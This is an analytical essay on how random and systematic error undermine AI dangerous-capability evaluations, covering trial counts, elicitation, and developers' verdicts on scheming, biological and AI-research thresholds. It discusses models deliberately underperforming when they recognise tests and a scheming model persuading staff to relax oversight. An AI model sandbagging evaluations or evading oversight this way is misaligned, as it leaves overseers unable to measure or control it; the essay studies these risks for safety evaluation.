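*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how an evaluator can combine results from a series of increasingly difficult tests. The model places dangers on a single scale of severity and estimates how dangerous a system is by the most severe danger that any test detects. It assumes that a test never detects an ability the system lacks, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

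How far the estimate falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests. In the simplest version, sensitivity is a constant k per unit of severity. For a system that is d units past a danger threshold, the chance that no test detects the crossing is:

chance of missing the crossing = e^(−k × d)

With a sensitivity of 0.5, evaluators have a 61 per cent chance of missing a system one unit past the threshold, but only an 8 per cent chance of missing one five units past it. A more dangerous system is easier to catch because it can pass more of the tests above the threshold. Evaluators lose much of this advantage if they have few tests for the most severe dangers. In one scenario, where the threshold is 5 and sensitivity drops from 0.5 to 0.1 above a severity of 6, the chance of missing a system at a severity of 10 rises from 8 to about 40 per cent.

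An evaluator can therefore conclude little from a series of failures above some level until she knows how sensitive the tests were at that level. Bova and colleagues chose their numbers purely for illustration and say that it is hard to infer the sensitivity of real tests. They also acknowledge that real tests can produce false positives. In that case, the most severe result among many tests could be due to luck, and the estimate would no longer be a lower bound. To clear a model, an evaluator would need an upper bound on what it can do, which Bova and colleagues leave to future work.

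### Errors that more trials cannot remove

All the bounds above assume that a model with the skill has some chance of showing it on each task. Poor elicitation can make that chance zero.

Suppose the colleague's model fails all ten tasks, and he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that his prompt and tools would stop it from showing the skill at all. If the setup works, a model with the skill would almost never fail all ten. The probability of ten failures is therefore about 0.2 if the model has the skill, and 1 if it lacks the skill and can't guess. If he started out thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that the model had the skill, he should still think there is a 17 per cent chance. A thousand more failures wouldn't change that figure, because a model that the setup blocks would fail those tasks too. Reducing the chance of a faulty setup to one in twenty would lower that figure to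 5 per cent.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects, how many patients took part and for how long. The thoroughness of a language model test depends partly on which tools the model can use. Righetti notes that models did much worse than PhD-level researchers on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, but only the researchers could use tools, which may explain part of the gap.

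A positive control can expose a test that no model could pass, such as one with a broken network. It is less useful when the prompt suits the control but not the model being evaluated. It can also give false reassurance when the evaluated model deliberately underperforms. Kaur points out that if the control doesn't hide its abilities, the test will look better at detecting them than it is for a model that does hide them.

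Deliberate underperformance also makes the results of separate tests depend on each other. If a model fails on purpose whenever it recognises that it is being evaluated, all its low scores have the same cause, and a hundred tests may provide little more evidence than one. Bova and colleagues say that if existing tests become less effective over time, systems could appear to be getting safer while they become more dangerous. Retesting with new tasks reduced the chance of wrongly clearing a model from 34 to 4 per cent when the failures were due to luck, but a model that deliberately fails the first set can also fail the second.

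## How far are published findings of a missing dangerous prerequisite affected?

Developers who say a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous ability often infer this, as the colleague did, from low scores on tests of a prerequisite. Whether chance alone could have changed that conclusion depends on how many tasks and runs there were, how noisy the scores were, what score the developer would have treated as dangerous, and how far below it the model scored.

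### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind has published an unusually explicit argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks a prerequisite for causing severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own circumstances and can use that knowledge. DeepMind then argues from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

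Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months reviewing this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they grade the evidence on each claim from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show the ability in DeepMind's tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
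| It lacks the ability that would matter in real use | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The reviewers accept that the model did badly on these tests. They grade the broader claims lower because a model could fail the tests for reasons other than lacking the capability, and because the tools, memory and instructions around a deployed model might supply what it lacks.

The tests also provide less evidence than a reader might expect from their number. DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them check essentially the same thing, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Suppose a model that has the ability fails each distinct test 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would fail all three about once in 37 attempts, compared with about once in 565,000 for eleven independent tests. The reviewers consider only two of the five stealth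 tests meaningful support for DeepMind's claim.

Random error comes up mainly in the comparison with people. DeepMind concedes that its human baselines are few and noisy. If a baseline came from five people whose scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, its standard error would be nearly 7 points, so noise could determine which scored higher if the model's score were close to the human average. The reviewers also object that DeepMind set a pass threshold arbitrarily, but they say the main disputes are about whether the tests measure the right abilities and whether the results carry over to real use. Running the same tests more times would not resolve these disputes.

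The effect of a testing error depends on whether severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness or only one of them. Suppose each finding that the model lacks an ability has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind's conclusion fails only if both findings are wrong, which has a probability of 1 per cent. The reviewers think one ability might be enough, because a stealthy model could find the information it needs in its instructions, and a model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. They therefore want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both. That argument fails if at least one finding is wrong, which has a probability of 19 per cent. If the two findings share a cause of error, such as deliberate underperformance, both probabilities move closer to 10 per cent.

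The reviewers' most serious doubt is whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. The reviewers point to two cases in which nobody involved needed to hide anything. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024, and the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code.

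These examples are weaker evidence than a case in which a model deliberately caused severe harm without stealth. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's losses were above it, but an accident shows only that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, and someone trying to cause such an outage might fail. Still, DeepMind offers little evidence that stealth is necessary beyond an analogy with human employees, so that assumption remains unproven.

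The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide whether to deploy a system that could cause severe harm, but they judged it by the standard for such a decision. They write that in other safety-critical industries this standard typically means a failure probability of around one in a billion. An evaluator using the formula for zero successes would need about three billion trials without a failure to show this at 95 per cent confidence. No behavioural test of a language model could meet that standard by itself, even with very little noise.

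### Developers' reports in 2025

Most developers explain less than DeepMind did about how they get from a test score to a conclusion. Stein-Perlman (2025) examined the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic explain why their models are not too dangerous, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He mainly criticizes the companies for rarely saying what result would have changed their minds.

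The reported biology results were often high. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3. It said o3 was nearing the top of the scale on one test, and on the other three o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless placed the model just below the level at which it would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Without a stated threshold, nobody outside the companies can work out how likely it is that chance put either model on the wrong side of it.

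Anthropic wrote that consistent success in certain hacking challenges is probably a minimum requirement for meaningfully helping with cyber operations, and that these challenges are therefore effective for ruling out risk. This reasoning is sound if the requirement is real and the tests are precise enough.

Anthropic treats its network challenges as a key indicator of catastrophic risk, but there were too few of them to measure a model's ability precisely. Claude Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of the three medium ones, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent on similar challenges. The improvement over Sonnet could also be luck. If the two models were equally able, there would still be a one-in-four chance that Opus did better on both challenges where their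 results differed. Noise alone could therefore have changed these results, though Anthropic's verdict also drew on other tests.

DeepMind's cyber results give the companies stronger support. Stein-Perlman concedes that the results were low enough to suggest the models lacked dangerous abilities, even though DeepMind didn't state its thresholds.

### When better testing raised the score

Several low scores rose sharply when someone tested again or counted differently. Stein-Perlman gives three examples.

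| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of cyber tests reported by Meta | 5% | 100% | Other researchers used better elicitation |
| DeepMind's test of AI research | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind counted several attempts instead of one |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic obtained the lower score, the evaluation organisation METR the higher |

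Meta had argued that its results ruled out dangerous cyber abilities. The repeat test, which used better elicitation, overturned the low score and showed that this argument was wrong. Stein-Perlman adds, however, that the model did not have dangerous abilities, so Meta's conclusion still held.

How to interpret the DeepMind example depends on what the score is meant to predict. If these scores were pass rates, eight independent attempts at 15 per cent each would give a 73 per cent chance of at least one success. The randomness that makes a single attempt a poor measure helps a user who can try several times and recognise the best result. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Such a model would pass this test 65 per cent of the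 time, compared with 10 per cent if it had only one attempt.

Anthropic's and METR's scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30. In Anthropic's own tests, the next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored only 0.03 higher than Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic warned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable, so differences in the test may explain part of the gap. Even so, having a different tester evaluate Sonnet 3.6 would have been more informative about what it could do than waiting for the next model.

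All three scores rose. Random error alone should lower about as many scores as it raises, so this fits systematic under-measurement. But it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Stein-Perlman says he picked examples of bad elicitation. None of the three shows that a model cleared by its developer was dangerous.

### Verdicts from 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic was treating its new models as having some dangerous biological abilities and disputing only whether they had the more severe ones. The *System Card* (2026) released with Claude Opus 5.5 places the model above the CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with making known chemical or biological weapons, but below CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered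 disqualifying in that model. These weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic is in effect treating the abilities Opus 5.5 lacks as prerequisites for CB-2.

The earlier verdicts were also uncertain. In June, Anthropic called its decision to place Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 much less clear than its decisions about previous models. At the start of September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion with some uncertainty. So the verdict on Opus 5.5 depends partly on an uncertain verdict about the model it resembled.

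Judging each model by its similarity to the previous one can also hide gradual progress. Suppose each release improves by 2 points on a test, and the measured difference between any two models has a standard error of 2 points. An evaluator comparing each release with the previous one would find no significant change about five times out of six. After five releases, the model would be 10 points better than the original, and comparing those two directly would almost certainly reveal the improvement.

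The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updated the thresholds for automating AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to its contents page. A finding of "below the threshold" from before such a change may not mean the same thing as one from after it.

For AI research, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 remained far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It added that external testing had produced consistent findings. METR (2026) says in the summary of its Opus 5.5 evaluation that it used five tasks, had ten business days of access and did not set out to verify any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's findings can be consistent with Anthropic's verdict and still add little support, since results from only five tasks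 can depend heavily on which tasks happened to be chosen.

Noise matters more for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released later that autumn and judged to be below the threshold for AI research, again a doubling of the pace of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that the accompanying estimate was a factor of 1.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When analysts refitted the statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher, which makes the verdict too close to call. If the estimate stayed the same, bringing the top of the interval below 2 would take roughly ten times as much independent data.

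The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in an investor filing that it had determined that it met this threshold. The threshold covers acceleration that the company observes or *expects*, and Anthropic said it had relied on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so the disclosure doesn't settle the dispute over Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz thinks the current models had already crossed the line. The interval supports neither view, so "undetermined" would have been the better verdict on the measured speed-up.

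Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. In one exercise, teams used the model to plan research on harmless stand-ins for a weapon. No team's plan, with this or any earlier model, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic doesn't say how high a score would have changed the verdict. Among the less reassuring results, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. These are participants' guesses, not results from a comparison group.

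Testers disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the GPT-6.2 models OpenAI also released that autumn. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that on OpenAI's own tests for two levels of biological danger, Astra scored slightly worse than its predecessor on those for the lower level and slightly better on those for the higher. One outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. OpenAI kept the model at the lower level. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra recognised the tests and held back, but random error or different tasks could also explain the disagreement. The groups could check how much those two factors contributed by exchanging tasks and repeating them.

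Some of the tests were small. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. If OpenAI marked each prediction right or wrong, a score of two thirds would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and more if results from the same academic tended to be similarly hard to predict. OpenAI calls this test exploratory, so the verdict may not have depended on it.

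OpenAI concluded that Astra reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. The two models scored very close together on OpenAI's pooled index of general capability, although other tests separated them clearly. The verdict on Sol therefore has to depend on the narrower tests, which are usually noisier.

### A trial of novices in the laboratory

Because all these verdicts are uncertain, a direct test is attractive. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from AI models available in mid-2025 and others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

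The trial measured how much models helped people, not whether a model has a prerequisite. A model may know everything a novice needs and still be little help, because the novice asks the wrong questions or can't carry out the instructions. A null result therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. But the trial gives more direct evidence than a knowledge test about whether novices could use these models to do dangerous laboratory work.

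Chance could easily explain the small difference in completion, and could also hide a large effect. The percentages correspond, for example, to four successes among 77 people and five among 76. For those counts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have shown a significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

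Hong and colleagues also combined results from the individual tasks, which more people completed. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85 per cent chance that the models helped and a 13 per cent chance that they at least doubled the success rate. This is good evidence against a tenfold improvement on a typical task, but poor evidence that there was no improvement. The models tested were also about a year old by the time Anthropic and OpenAI released the ones described above.

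*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends planning such studies around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern and giving them at least 95 per cent power to detect it. If that effect were a doubling from 6.6 per cent, a trial would need more than 500 people in each group. The paper also recommends that researchers use an equivalence test, which determines whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter, instead of reporting "no significant difference". If a doubling were the smallest effect that mattered, the estimate for a typical task would fail this test because its interval extends well above 2.

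### How many trials a claim of absence needs

Evaluations of models alone can apply the same principle. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim of absence as a test in which the evaluator assumes that the model is dangerous until the results show otherwise. She chooses a success rate p₀ that would be unacceptable, runs n independent trials and counts k successes. At the usual 5 per cent level, she can claim that the model's rate is below p₀ only if:

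probability of k or fewer successes in n trials at rate p₀ ≤ 0.05

If p₀ is 5 per cent, she needs at least 59 trials, and with only 59 the model must fail every one. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent, which she would want to clear, would often succeed at least once in 59 trials. If she runs more trials, she can allow a success or two.

| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model with a 1% success rate |
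|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous ability had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. This is the most direct evidence that random error undermines published findings. It means the evaluators had not done enough to rule out the abilities, not that the models had them. Even a study that satisfies the formula may contain too little evidence if its trials partly repeat the same task.

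Their paper also offers a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as it arrives and stops as soon as it is strong enough. When the model truly lacks the ability, this test needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average.

For rare harms, even an efficient test may be unaffordable, and Kaur proves that more varied prompts can't make up for too few trials.

Evaluators who test several abilities also need to decide how cautious to be about each. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi correct for the number of abilities, which makes it harder to claim that any one is absent. With four abilities and a p₀ of 5 per cent, their simplest correction (Bonferroni) raises the minimum number of trials for each from 59 to 86. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that the same correction can hide real risks. Both papers favour caution, but they start from opposite assumptions. Researchers running a study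 like the novice trial usually assume that AI makes no difference until the data show otherwise. A stricter test then makes a real danger harder to find, whereas it makes a model harder to clear if the evaluator assumes danger from the start.

Developers accept the general point. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its guidance that a rigorous analysis of test results should account for statistical uncertainty and that the tests should elicit a model's abilities properly. For readers to check the verdict, a report would also need to state its threshold, the number of tasks and runs, and the margin of error.

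### Assumptions that more trials cannot test

Even with enough trials, a finding that a model lacks a skill can still fail to show that the model is safe if the skill was never a prerequisite for harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions evaluators make when they argue from test results to safety. To conclude that an existing model is safe, evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm, brought out the model's full ability, and chosen tasks that any dangerous model could do.

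Evaluators who want early warning about future models also assume that the skills they watch for, called precursor capabilities, are prerequisites. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are plausible, such as a model learning basic programming before it can write code with a hidden back door. But they say the general assumption "cannot, at present, be rigorously justified", because there are no good methods for determining which capabilities will come first. Liu and colleagues' experiments on the order of learning don't justify it either, since an observed order can't prove that a skill is a prerequisite.

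A true prerequisite may also give too little warning. If the prerequisite and the dangerous ability result from the same improvement, they may appear close together, and a developer who tests only every few months could miss the interval between them. Noisy tests make this worse, because missing the prerequisite in one round delays the warning until the next.

Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators who understand a field as well as an attacker does might be able to show that every practical way for a person to build a weapon requires a certain skill. They are less optimistic about showing this for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would use. By this reasoning, a claim about biological weapons is easier to defend than DeepMind's claim about scheming.

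Their list, which they call non-exhaustive, contains no assumption about random error, so a developer could justify every assumption on it and still base a verdict on four hacking challenges. Regulators who adopt the list should also require evaluations to include enough independent trials to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to stop the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions behind the evaluations are very likely to hold. They believe that several of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so their rule would come close to banning the development of high-risk systems when evaluations are the only justification. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) supports a less drastic conclusion. It argues that a successful test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, so developers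 can use evaluations to decide when precautions must begin, but not to prove that no precautions are needed.

### How far margins and precautions protect

Developers have two good replies. One is that many scores are too low for noise to change the verdict. On the earlier test with a pass mark of 50 and a standard error of measurement of 10.6 points, a model with a true score of 50 would score 10 or below less than once in 10,000 attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls tests of dangerous capabilities conservative when developers demonstrate a large margin of safety. Its example is GPT-2, an old model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. However, it is hard to rule out that later improvements to the tools around a model will make the model dangerous.

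A wide margin gives less protection against systematic error. Meta reported a score of 5 per cent on cyber tests, which looks like an ample margin, but better elicitation raised it to 100 per cent. A developer that relies on a margin therefore needs evidence that its elicitation was good, such as evidence that an outside team tried hard to raise the score and failed.

The other reply is that developers sometimes apply safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give the kind of help with dangerous weapons that its policy aims to prevent, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3 (*System card*, 2025). Treating an inconclusive result as a reason for caution makes a false finding of absence less likely, because the company doesn't claim the capability is absent.

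Anthropic did not extend that caution to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it judged to be below the threshold. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet was less capable than Opus, but this doesn't show that Sonnet lacked dangerous abilities. A precautionary policy still needs a threshold, and noise affects the test results of models just below it.

Safeguards can also reduce the harm from a wrong verdict. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, even though it placed the model below CB-2. If that verdict is wrong, a user who wants help with a novel weapon must still get past the safeguards. Filters on users' requests give no such protection if the verdict on AI research is wrong, because that danger comes largely from the company's own use of the model.

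As models improve, their measured capabilities get closer to the thresholds for danger, so test errors are more likely to change the conclusion. *Safety Cases* says arguments from inability can be strong but will scale poorly, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Noise did not affect the conclusion that GPT-2 was not dangerous, but it could for Mythos 5.2, whose estimated speed-up was 1.88 against a threshold of 2.
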